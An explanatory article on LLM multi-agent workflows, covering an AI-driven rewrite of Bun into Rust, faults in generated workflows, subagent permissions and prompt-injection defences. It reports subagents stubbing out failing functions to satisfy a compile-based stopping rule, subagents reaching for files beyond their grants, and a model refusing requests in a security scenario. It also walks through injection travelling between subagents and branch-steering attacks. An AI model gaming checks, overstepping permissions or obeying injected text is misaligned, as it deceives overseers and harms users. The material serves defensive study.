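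In the main loop, one subagent wrote code, two or more reviewers looked for reasons it was wrong, and another subagent applied the corrections. The reviewers didn't see the reasoning of the subagent that wrote the code. Sumner tried the loop on three files before running it on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 subagents worked at once, and half of these subagents were reviewers while the group fixed about 16,000 compiler errors. The reviewers caught bugs in code that compiled. In one case, the program gave memory to a library for later use but freed it immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

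The workflows also went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, subagents sharing one copy of the project began disrupting one another's work with version-control commands, and Sumner had Claude ban those commands in the workflow. Later, subagents whose goal was to get the code to compile put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that didn't compile, which satisfied the stopping rule without fixing the functions. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

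Bun already had an unusually thorough test suite, and because its tests were in TypeScript, they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, the suite makes about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the rewrite on 14 May 2026, after every test passed on all six platforms, with none skipped or deleted. Few projects have tests this thorough, so the case is weaker evidence for jobs where only models review the work.

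The tokens used before the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or $114 per original file. Lockwood (2026) notes in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that this figure doesn't seem to include the cost of the servers that ran the tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced, and all had been fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, the code inside an assertion (a check that a condition holds) always runs. The Rust version had a necessary step inside a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, which broke automatic reloading of edited pages in some projects. Another fault, a placeholder number that nobody had replaced, lowered the maximum number of stored file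 names from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some projects hit that limit.

These faults got past the Claude author, the Claude reviewers and the tests. The reviewers may have missed them because the code looked right to the same model that wrote it. Sumner didn't report a comparison with reviewers using another company's models, so this is a guess.

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) confirmed this in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now* by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program. Prisma also put the Rust version into production and found that it behaved better on Prisma's service than the previous stable release, but warned that the translated code still needed review. About 4% of the code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that memory is used correctly.

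Bun (2026) released version 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. The next release, Bun 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, at least 15 of which its notes label as regressions from 1.4.0. Some of these regressions may come from the rewrite and others from the many features added in 1.4, but the notes don't separate the two.

Meanwhile, unreviewed changes accumulated. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's coding bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, later put the total from all contributors at more than 5,000. Someone has to decide whether to merge each one, though an open proposal isn't a defect and many of these may be fixes.

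## Finding and reducing faults in generated workflows

Verifiers check what subagents produce, but the fault may be in the script that generated the subagents' instructions. A script can finish without an error, and every subagent can answer in the required form, even though the script is the wrong program for the task. The runtime can detect code that doesn't run, but it can't compare the code with what the user wanted.

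### Faults that raise no error

DynaFlow is a research system whose main agent can answer a question itself, use a tool, or write a JavaScript workflow that uses much the same functions as Claude Code's workflows. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports three recurring defects in the workflows this agent writes, all of which could occur in the audit of 50 web routes for missing login checks.

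In *premise injection*, the main agent presents its own claim as fact, and the claim decides the answer. Suppose it skims the project and tells every auditor that a shared component already checks the login for all administrator pages. If that component covers only requests that read data, the auditors will approve routes that let a stranger change data. Adding auditors doesn't help, because they all start from the same false statement.

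In a *verification defect*, the script steers the verifier towards an expected answer or gives it no way to disagree. For example, the prompt might read "Confirm that this route lacks a login check." The required answer format can cause the same problem and is easier to overlook. If the schema makes the verifier rate each fault as low, medium or high, the verifier can't report that there is no fault.

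In an *information-flow defect*, something that a later subagent needs never reaches it. This line asks a subagent to merge the audits:

```javascript
const report = await agent(`Summarise these findings: ${audits}`)
```

If each audit is an object with several fields, JavaScript converts it to the text `[object Object]`. The merging subagent receives that text 50 times instead of the findings. The line is valid code, and the subagent may still return a fluent summary. Writing `JSON.stringify(audits)` inside the braces would pass on the findings.

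Li and colleagues give real examples that are almost as obvious. For a geometry problem, an untrained model wrote a workflow that checked a derivation the model had supplied and then returned fixed numbers. For a chemistry question, its workflow ran two analyses in sequence but passed nothing from the first to the second, and it lacked a statement to return a result.

### Training a model to write workflows

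The same study measured how much training can help. The main agent was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. In the first stage, a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Max, wrote workflows for questions from two web-research datasets, HotpotQA and BrowseComp. The researchers kept 2,257 examples in which the workflow led to a correct answer and left the solving to subagents. They then trained the main agent to reproduce the reasoning and program in each example.

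In the second stage, another model looked for the three defects in each program. It saw the question and the program but not the answer, and it had to quote the lines that showed a defect. Only 712 of the 2,257 examples passed, although all 2,257 had led to correct answers. If the reviewing model judged well, a correct answer is weak evidence that a workflow is sound, but Li and colleagues don't report how often the model agreed with human reviewers. The main agent then trained further on the 712 examples that passed.

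The subagents always ran on the original Qwen model, so any improvement came from the main agent. The test had 688 questions in six sets. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers. Self-Refine, the strongest competing method, has a single agent criticise and revise its own answer.

| Benchmark (questions) | Untrained, no workflow | Untrained, workflow required | Trained, workflow required | Self-Refine |
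|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (30) | 28 | 23 | 30 | 29 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 28 | 21 | 30 | 28 |
| AIME 2026 (30) | 28 | 21 | 30 | 28 |
| PolyMATH, multilingual mathematics (200) | 148 | 140 | 181 | 175 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science (198) | 165 | 154 | 168 | 175 |
| HotpotQA, linking facts from several sources (200) | 95 | 163 | 167 | 96 |
| All (688) | 492 | 522 | 606 | 531 |
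| All except HotpotQA (488) | 397 | 359 | 439 | 435 |

Before training, requiring a workflow lowered accuracy on five of the six benchmarks. After training, the system answered 88.08% of questions correctly. When the trained agent could choose whether to use a workflow, it answered 47.1% of questions without one and still scored 87.94%, using an average of 2.4 subagents per question instead of 4.2. Given the same choice, the untrained agent scored 65.12%, which is lower than its score when it answered every question directly.

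DynaFlow's headline result is a 10.9-point lead over Self-Refine, but 71 of its 75 additional correct answers are on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues point out that the workflows could search the web on that benchmark and Self-Refine could not. On the 488 questions from other benchmarks, DynaFlow got 439 right and Self-Refine got 435. A fairer baseline for HotpotQA is the untrained model with web search and no workflow, which got 155 right, compared with 163 for untrained workflows and 167 for trained ones. HotpotQA also supplied part of the training data.

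Training therefore did more to stop workflows from doing harm than to make them outperform simpler methods. The rise from 359 to 439 outside HotpotQA is large, and it is encouraging that training on web research carried over to mathematics. But a single agent revising its own work did about as well without training.

The value of filtering for the three defects is less certain. The second stage raised the total from 588 to 606. Outside HotpotQA, the agent did slightly worse with workflows than without them after the first stage (424 against 433), and slightly better with them after the second (439 against 428). But the second stage also involved additional training. Li and colleagues note that separating its effect from that of filtering requires a comparison with training on the same number of randomly chosen examples, which they don't report.

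Earlier systems learned mainly from results. In *MAS-GPT*, Ye, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried more than 40 multi-agent designs on questions with known answers and kept the designs that answered correctly. They assigned the same design to similar questions, had a model adapt it to each one, and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 11,442 pairs of question and program. Without this training, the model could not write an effective multi-agent program. Training on more examples generally led to fewer programs that failed to run. With Llama-3-70B as the subagents, the generated programs averaged 65.5% on eight benchmarks, versus 59.8% for a single call to the same model. With the stronger Qwen2.5-72B, the gain on five benchmarks was only 1.8 points.

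*FlowReasoner* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first trained a model on examples from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many workflows and a reward favours the better ones. The reward depended mostly on whether the resulting code passed its tests. Reinforcement learning added little. On three programming benchmarks, it raised the 14-billion-parameter version's score from 81.50% to 81.89% and the 7-billion version's from 78.89% to 80.53%. The method also uses test results to revise each new workflow over ten rounds, so it suits only requests that come with tests.

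Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, trained a model by reinforcement learning with a simpler reward, essentially 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model names the subagents and the connections between them, and a fixed program builds the system from that description. This rules out many coding errors because the model doesn't write free-form code, but the model must commit to the whole plan before it receives any results.

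DynaFlow's second stage is meant to address a flaw in rewarding workflows for correct answers. If the main agent works out the answer itself and tells a verifier to confirm it, the workflow still gets the full reward whenever that answer is right. On a harder question, the same approach produces a wrong answer stated with confidence.

### Checks before the run

Most users can't retrain the model that writes their workflows, but they can have the script checked before it starts dozens of subagents. There are four main kinds of check, listed here from least to most demanding.

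| Check | Example of a fault it can catch | Example of a fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | A missing bracket, or a required field left empty | A valid script that audits the wrong folder |
| Static analysis, which examines the code without running it | A step that uses a result no earlier step produces | A file list that omits older `.js` routes |
| Trial run on a few items | A prompt that contains `[object Object]` | A fault that affects only routes outside the trial |
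| Review by a model | A verifier told to "confirm" a finding | A false premise that the reviewer also believes |

#### Valid form and correct meaning

*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) measured how little the first kind of check can guarantee. The study tested six models on IBM's Concert Workflows, a product in which users describe an IT task and a model assembles a workflow from ready-made blocks. It used 29 requests based on real ones, such as finding and closing particular network ports on a cloud service. Each model attempted every request eight times with each of two generators, for 2,784 runs in total.

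The older generator wrote the whole workflow in one model call. The newer one writes the variables first, then the main blocks, and then the blocks inside loops and conditions. Both check the result and try to repair it, but the newer one tries simple fixes in ordinary code before it calls a model. Wrenn and colleagues counted a workflow as structurally successful if it fitted the product's format, passed the validation checks and displayed correctly. The six models' success rates rose from a range of 31.5–82.8% with the older generator to 74.1–97.8% with the newer one.

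Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether valid workflows did what the user had asked. It graded three workflows for each request, and a request counted as satisfied if at least two passed. The table shows the results for the newer generator.

| Model | Valid structure | Requests satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97.8% | 6.9% |
| Mistral Medium | 96.1% | 44.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 95.7% | 34.5% |
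| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.5% | 55.2% |
| Granite 4 Small | 84.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.1% | 34.5% |

With the newer generator, gpt-oss-120b had the best structure of any model but the worst results. It often wrote a workflow containing only a comment that the necessary actions were unavailable, which is valid but does nothing. With the older generator, it had produced valid structure in 82.8% of runs and satisfied 24.1% of requests, so measuring structure alone would have made the switch to the newer generator look like an improvement.

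The satisfaction figures are rough. Wrenn and colleagues have not yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, and with only 29 requests, each one accounts for 3.4 percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's best models would probably do better. These limitations do not explain the empty workflows, which a person could recognise immediately.

#### Static analysis and trial runs

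Fan and Ma (2026), in *CHATDIFY*, compared the value of checking a workflow before running it with that of test runs. Their system, ChatDify, writes workflows for Dify, a platform where users build applications by connecting blocks called nodes. Its static checks look for circular dependencies, unreachable nodes, missing settings, and references to data that no earlier node produces or that has the wrong type.

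If the workflow passes, ChatDify makes up test inputs and runs the workflow on them in a sandbox. If the run finishes without an error, a model judges whether the request, the workflow and the output match. ChatDify sends any failure back for repair, for up to three rounds. The table gives the share of 100 tasks that succeeded when the researchers removed some of the checks.

| Checks in use | Qwen-3.7 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-v4 |
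|---|---|---|---|
| Static and runtime | 96% | 91% | 75% |
| Runtime only | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| Static only | 73% | 71% | 44% |
| Neither | 71% | 60% | 33% |

Removing the runtime checks lowered success by 20 to 31 points, compared with 3 to 8 points for the static checks. Static checks are still worthwhile because they take so few resources to run. Without them, all three models used more tokens, up to 22% more for GLM-5.1, probably because simple errors weren't caught until the trial run.

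The runtime figures probably overstate how well the method works. A task counted as a success only if the model judge approved it, but the same judge had guided the repairs, and it ran on the same model that wrote the workflow. Some repairs may have passed the judge without meeting a user's needs. The "static only" results also exactly match ChatDify's results after a single round, including the token count, so part of the gain may come from having two more attempts. Because the runtime checks combine a trial run with a model's judgement, the experiment can't show which matters more.

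Static analysis is also easier in Dify than in Claude Code. A Dify workflow is a diagram whose nodes all exist before the run, so a checker can trace each piece of data from one node to the next. Yue and colleagues note that loops and agents created during a run are hard to validate this way. A Claude Code script, for example, may start 50 subagents or 500, depending on what the first one finds. A short program can still use simple rules to flag an `agent()` call without a schema, a prompt that omits an instruction such as "don't touch the billing code", or a subagent with more tools than its work needs.

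A developer can first test a Claude Code script without using any tokens, because the script affects the project only through its subagents. The test replaces `agent()` with a function that records each prompt and returns a prepared answer, and uses simple versions of the runtime's other functions. The recorded prompts would show any `[object Object]` that appeared in place of data. If some of the prepared answers are `null`, the developer can also see whether the script reports failed routes or drops them.

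The next step is to run real subagents on a small slice of the work. The choice of slice matters more than it might seem. Suppose that the script mishandles five of the 50 routes, perhaps because a different component checks their logins. The chance that five routes picked at random include at least one of them is

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × 42/47 × 41/46) ≈ 42%

A random trial of that size would usually miss the problem. The owner would do better to pick different kinds of routes: one with a known fault, one that a shared component protects, one in an older file format and one that anyone may visit. The owner can create the known fault by deleting a login check in a copy of the project. The trial should include the step that lists the files, because starting from a handwritten list would skip one of the most likely sources of error.

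#### Review by a model

Rules in code cannot recognise a false premise, so a reviewer has to read the program to find premise injection and steered verification. DynaFlow's screening step is a useful pattern for this review. The reviewer sees the request and the program, but not the main agent's reasoning or an expected answer, and must quote the lines it objects to. Ordinary software can then confirm that the quoted lines exist, which guards against invented evidence but not poor judgement.

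For the route audit, the owner could ask a fresh model session to list every factual claim in the subagents' prompts that did not come from the request. The list would include the claim about administrator pages, which the owner or a subagent could then check against the code. The owner could also ask whether each verifier is free to reject a finding, and what information each subagent needs but doesn't get from the script. Yue and colleagues conclude that checks are most useful when they are meaningful, use few resources and come before steps that use many. Using one session to review a script before it starts 101 subagents fits that description well.

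A reviewer running on the model that wrote the script may share its misunderstandings, just as a verifier may share a finder's.

### Rewording the request

Another check is to ask for the workflow again in different words. In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing generators produce the same workflow when a request is reworded but means the same thing. They wrote five variants of each of 1,255 tasks in programming, mathematics and question answering: a paraphrase, a version with a compatible extra requirement, and three with increasing numbers of altered, missing or misplaced words.

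They scored the similarity of two workflows from 0 to 1, once by their steps and once by the dependencies between steps. For the first score, suppose that the original request gives a workflow of five steps and the reworded one gives four, and that three steps match in the same order. The matching steps are 3/4 of the new workflow and 3/5 of the old one, and the score combines the two shares:

2 × 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ (0.75 + 0.6) ≈ 0.67

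The next table gives the average of both scores for AFlow (one workflow per family of tasks), ScoreFlow (one workflow per question) and RobustFlow, the researchers' own generator.

| Change to the request | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Extra requirement | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

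The existing generators were inconsistent even when the wording stayed the same and the researchers had set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which removes most deliberate randomness. Rewording usually increased the differences.

RobustFlow trains a model to generate consistent workflows when the same request is worded differently. For each group of six wordings, it collects candidate workflows and picks the one that performs best, using frequency mainly to break ties. It then trains the model to prefer that workflow for all six. The resulting system was more consistent, but its average task score of 87.79 was 6.92 points below FlowReasoner's.

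Consistency is an imperfect sign of correctness. Two different workflows can both be right, and an extra requirement may be a good reason to change the plan. A generator can also be consistent because it ignores the details of the request and falls back on a generic workflow. Xu and colleagues think AFlow did this when it scored higher under heavy noise than with the original wording.

Comparing workflows is still an easy way to find decisions that the request left open. Before the audit, the owner could ask for the script in two fresh sessions, worded differently, and compare the two scripts. If one searches only `.ts` files and the other also searches `.js` files, the request didn't make clear which file types to search. Scripts that agree may still share a mistake, so the owner also needs to try the script on routes with known faults.

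## Limiting what each subagent can read and do

Even a sound script can start subagents with access to far more than they need. Least privilege means giving each subagent only the tools and files its task requires. In the audit of 50 web routes for missing login checks, each auditor has to read one route file and the shared components that handle logins. It has no reason to change files, send data over the network or open the file with the database passwords. These limits determine how much harm it can do if it makes a mistake or follows instructions in text written by a stranger.

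The developer of a static workflow can set permissions for each role because every role is known beforehand. When a model writes the workflow, the main agent invents the roles during the task, and the number of subagents may depend on what the first one finds. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, point out that traditional network security relies on users and services that administrators set up before deployment. Agents that create other agents at runtime don't fit that approach.

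Some harnesses pass the parent agent's context and tools on to its subagents. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source harness, Cai and colleagues found that a subagent could receive the parent's whole chat history and, by default, every tool except those for managing sessions. A malicious instruction in the parent's context could then reach every subagent below it. Deleting the instruction from the parent's context would not remove it from subagents that were already running, because each has its own copy. Subagents that start from a short prompt for one task, as in a Claude Code workflow, are less exposed, because the instruction reaches them only if that prompt includes it.

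Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each subagent's rights when it starts. The rights can't change afterwards, a parent can't grant a right it lacks, and software outside the model checks every tool call against the record. The subagent's role determines which parts of the parent's memory it receives, and a shared log lets the parent revoke information it has already passed on. The registry can't determine whether the rights it enforces were sensible to grant. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that even if no agent ever obeyed malicious text, the system would still have to decide whether an agent may read a given dataset.

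In Claude Code, workflow subagents follow the user's permission rules. Anthropic advises users to allow the necessary tools before a long run so that permission prompts don't interrupt it. But a rule that the user adds to let one subagent run a test command may also apply to 50 others that only need to read.

### How well models assign permissions

*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a model manages subagents, including how it assigns permissions. The benchmark has 41 synthetic scenarios in law, medicine, engineering, business and science, with 258 rounds, each of which is a user request. New or replaced files arrive before 44 rounds and can make earlier answers wrong.

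Twelve models each served as the main agent. The main agent could read only text, and only some of the files, so it had to delegate. For each subagent, it wrote a prompt and chose a worker model, a set of tools and a list of permitted files. It could also write workflows with the same `agent()`, `parallel()` and `pipeline()` functions as in Claude Code. Every main agent had the same two worker models, so differences in the results should come from the main agent. The workers were Gemma 4 31B for text, images and video, and a smaller Gemma model for audio. Ordinary commands, rather than a model, checked the answers.

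The overall score is

SMS = TCR × (TPP + ROC + WPP + MCA) ÷ 4

where SMS stands for Subagent-Management Score, and:

- TCR is the share of rounds that the system completed correctly.
- TPP is the share of granted tool types that the subagents used.
- ROC is the share of subagents that respected a simple rule: a read-only job comes with no tool that can change files.
- WPP is the number of files the subagents opened divided by the number they were allowed to open.
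- MCA measures whether workers chosen for images, video or audio actually opened such files. Text workers always count as correct.

For Claude Fable 5, the four management measures average (76.4 + 98.8 + 49.2 + 97.9) ÷ 4 = 80.6%. The model completed 74.4% of the rounds, so its overall score is 0.744 × 0.806 = 60.0%.

| Main agent | SMS | TCR | WPP | TPP | MCA | ROC | Cost of main agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
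| Claude Fable 5 | 60.0% | 74.4% | 49.2% | 76.4% | 97.9% | 98.8% | $92.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% | 69.8% | 96.7% | 95.9% | $23.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.0% | 63.6% | 47.5% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 98.7% | $43.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 50.4% | 66.3% | 44.4% | 67.4% | 96.7% | 95.4% | $22.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 63.2% | 40.8% | 77.3% | 97.6% | 98.8% | $19.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% | 76.4% | 92.9% | 97.3% | $20.5 |
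| Kimi K2.6 | 49.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 76.8% | 93.9% | 92.0% | $28.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 61.6% | 43.2% | 77.3% | 95.2% | 99.4% | $39.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.4% | 58.9% | 46.3% | 73.9% | 96.5% | 98.5% | $1.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.4% | 60.9% | 40.7% | 72.5% | 96.2% | 95.7% | $15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.9% | 56.6% | 37.9% | 79.0% | 95.5% | 97.7% | $3.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15.3% | 34.5% | 11.7% | 22.4% | 57.2% | 85.8% | $0.8 |

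Apart from GLM-4.7-Flash, the models rarely gave a read-only subagent a tool that could change files, and they usually chose the right worker for images and sound. They were much worse at choosing which files each subagent could open. Whichever model was the main agent, subagents opened fewer than half the files they had permission to open.

The overall score partly hides this problem because it averages the file-permission measure with two others on which most models do well. If Fable 5 had given subagents access to so many unnecessary files that its WPP fell to almost zero, it would still have scored about 51%. The separate measures are therefore more useful than the total for judging safety.

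However, an unused grant isn't always excessive. A subagent that has to find one contract in a folder of 200 may need access to all of them, even if it opens only three. A verifier may need a second file only when the first looks wrong. Conversely, a subagent that opens every irrelevant file in its grant gets a perfect WPP. WPP counts what subagents used, so it doesn't measure whether they had only the access they needed, as least privilege requires. It also gives every file equal weight, although one unused password file can matter more than 100 unused pictures.

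Some of the excess is probably real, because the scenarios deliberately include irrelevant folders. Xiong and colleagues also found no sign that broad grants helped main agents complete more rounds, though they didn't rerun the same models with narrower grants.

Subagents also tried to open files outside their grants, an average of 0.48 times per subagent under GPT-5.5 and 5.78 times under DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two main agents had nearly the same WPP. The grants may have been too narrow, or the prompts may not have made clear where to look. In either case, the harness had to enforce the limits because the subagents did not reliably stay within them.

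Each model had only one run, so small differences between them mean little. Even if the rounds were independent, a completion rate of 74.4% over 258 rounds would have a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points. Ten of the models have overall scores within 9.9 points of one another, and another run could easily change their order. Fable 5 might also pass 50% on WPP in a second run. Low file precision is a more reliable finding, since it appears in all twelve models.

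Fable 5's result also includes work by Claude Opus 4.8, which took over when Fable 5 refused a request. This happened 124 times, mostly in one security scenario. The fixed workers are another limitation, because stronger workers might make up for poor management.

### How malicious text moves between subagents

Broad permissions become more dangerous when subagents read text from strangers. Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly obeys text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction. Suppose that the owner of the web application also runs a workflow on bug reports from the public. One subagent summarises each report and another changes the code:

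```javascript
const summary = await agent(`Summarise bug report ${id}.`)
await agent(`Fix this bug: ${summary}`)
```

The first subagent may only be able to read, but the script stores its answer in `summary` and then inserts it into the prompt of a subagent that can edit files. The script handles the summary as data and can't follow instructions in it, but the second subagent receives it in the same prompt as its real instructions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes this as an injection that travels between subagents as a trusted summary.

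The script's return value can carry the same text to the main agent, which may have broader permissions and may write the next workflow. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) measured both routes in a system with an orchestrator and specialised agents. Attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that manipulated the orchestrator succeeded 28%. Each successful attack on the orchestrator did more harm because it could affect the whole system. These rates depend on the system and its models, so they don't predict how often such attacks would work in Claude Code.

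In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews subagents' actions. Claude Code marks each prompt from the script as computed text, so the classifier doesn't treat it as a request from the user. A malicious sentence that gets into `summary` therefore doesn't count as the user's permission.

The origin of text matters even when no model misunderstands it. Before version 2.1.210, the keyword `ultracode` could start a workflow from a relayed pull-request comment or webhook (an automatic message from another service), because the harness gave a stranger's text the same effect as the user's. Now an application built on Anthropic's toolkit has to mark keyboard input as human before the keyword will work, and scheduled prompts no longer trigger it. A relayed comment can still influence a model that can decide for itself to start a workflow.

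Malicious text can also survive a restart. If the owner discovers an injection and relaunches the same script, Claude Code can reuse the saved summary from the first run. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) requires that recovery not use the suspect message, the program that came from it or anything else derived from either. For the bug reports, the owner should start a new run without the suspect report.

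### Quarantine, structured answers and sandboxes

Anthropic recommends quarantine for workflows that sort public messages. Subagents that read untrusted public content can't take high-privilege actions, so other subagents carry those out. In the bug-report workflow, the subagent that reads the reports would have no tools for editing files, running commands or sending messages.

Even when the two roles are separate, the script still passes information between them. A schema can limit that information. For example, the reader could return one of ten areas of the application and one of three severity levels instead of a summary. The author of a report could then cause at most 30 different answers, none of which could contain a sentence addressed to the next subagent.

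But a schema doesn't ensure that the answers are true, so a malicious report could still lead the reader to rate a trivial fault as severe or name the wrong area. If the schema includes a free-text field for details, the original problem returns. Small influences also add up over many reports. A choice among 30 possible answers carries about as much information as 4.9 yes-or-no answers, so 50 reports carry about as much as 245. *Trident* (2026) therefore limits how much its planning model may learn from untrusted data over the whole task.

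The narrow schema also makes the fixer's job harder, because the area and severity alone don't identify what is wrong. Giving the fixer the full description would help it do its job better, but would also give the report's author more influence over it. One compromise is to treat the fixer as another untrusted reader. It can work in an isolated copy of the project with no passwords or network access, and a person or a separate process can decide whether to accept its changes.

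A sandbox enforces such limits through the operating system, so they don't depend on the model's judgment. Giving a subagent its own copy of the project is weaker because it prevents conflicting edits but doesn't by itself stop the subagent from reading files elsewhere. A sandbox also doesn't prevent misuse of a channel it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where a misled agent can still send private data in a plausible message. The harness therefore also has to check where data came from and where it is going. *SafeFlow* (2026) does this by tracking suspect data through delegations and messages, and holding risky final actions until it has checked the whole path.

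### Fixing the program before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, goes further by fixing the program before any untrusted text can affect it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains the design using the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request, which CaMeL trusts. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
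2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from the chat text, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and returns only a value of the required type, here an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks these labels and allows or denies the call.

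An instruction in the chat can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never sees the chat. But the instruction can make the quarantined model return a wrong but validly formatted address. To prevent messages from going there, a policy in the fifth step can refuse to send to an address from an untrusted source.

That policy would also block Bob's real address if it came from the same channel, since the labels show where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Such restrictions affect ordinary work. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL and their extension of it, CaMeLoT, both blocked 17 of the plans. Another 22 plans failed under both systems because they didn't do what the user had asked. A stronger planning model would probably reduce those failures.

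CaMeLoT checks the program before it runs. It maps the code's possible steps, then searches for a path that breaks a rule, such as "never disconnect a computer without approval". If it finds one, it describes the path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. In the bug-report workflow, a similar check could reject a script that passes a reader's free text to a subagent with editing tools. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT includes loop paths that may never occur in practice, so it can reject some safe programs.

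A Claude Code workflow offers only part of CaMeL's protection. Text that a subagent reads can't rewrite a running script, and the script itself can't open files. But the main agent may have read untrusted files before writing the script, the subagents that read such files may have powerful tools, and the script's variables aren't labeled with the source of their contents.

Untrusted data can also influence which branch a fixed program takes. If a script closes bug reports that the reader labels as duplicates, a false label can make it close a genuine report without any change to the code. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, calls this problem branch steering.

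*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested these attacks on a benchmark of 101 tasks. In the 74 attack configurations shared by the existing systems, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent loop and 87.8% against the adapted version of CaMeL. Fixing the program in advance therefore gave almost no protection against them. The paper's own design, COBRA, sets limits in advance on the values and destinations that each branch may use. It reduced attack success to 0% on the benchmark and still completed 97% of the tasks when there was no attack. For the bug reports, the equivalent would be to let the "duplicate" branch add a label, which a person can remove, but not let it delete the report.

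### When untrusted data has to change the program

Some tasks can't follow a program that the model wrote before seeing any results. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to retrieve sales figures from a billing service. The service responds that the address the agent used no longer exists. A fixed program would keep failing at the same call, so the agent has to read the current documentation and change its plan.

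The permissions an agent needs can also depend on what it discovers. In another of the paper's examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service crashes. The agent starts with permission to read the code and run tests, then learns that the evidence is in a log file on the production system. The agent can't tell which files it needs next until it reads the log, so nobody can list those files in the initial permissions. Granting access to everything in advance would defeat least privilege.

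*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests existing defences on such tasks. The benchmark's 60 tasks all require the agent to revise its plan and include helpful instructions from outside sources, such as a request to log in before paying. The researchers combined these tasks with malicious instructions to make 560 attack cases. The table shows results for GPT-4o. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, Progent adjusts tool permissions during the task, and DRIFT starts from a plan but lets a model approve changes to it.

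| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the models tested. An agent that does nothing would do as well on these two measures. DRIFT kept more than half of GPT-4o's usefulness and stopped nearly all attacks, which is the best compromise in the table. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55.0% of tasks when there were no attacks, and attacks against it succeeded 9.0% of the time.

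The researchers chose only tasks that a fixed plan can't handle, so CaMeL may still be useful for others. In AgentDojo, the older benchmark on which CaMeL did well, only six of 97 tasks need a revised plan. Real work probably falls between these two sets of tasks. We also can't infer much about today's models from the attack figures, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Li, Wen and colleagues describe their attacks as weak against the latest models.

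However, if untrusted data can change the plan, a malicious page can try to change it too. Xiang and colleagues suggest letting a model judge each proposed change without seeing the text that prompted it. In the billing example, the judge would see the old address, the new address and the user's request, but not the web page that recommended the change. This gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the judge, though a misleading new address could still look reasonable.

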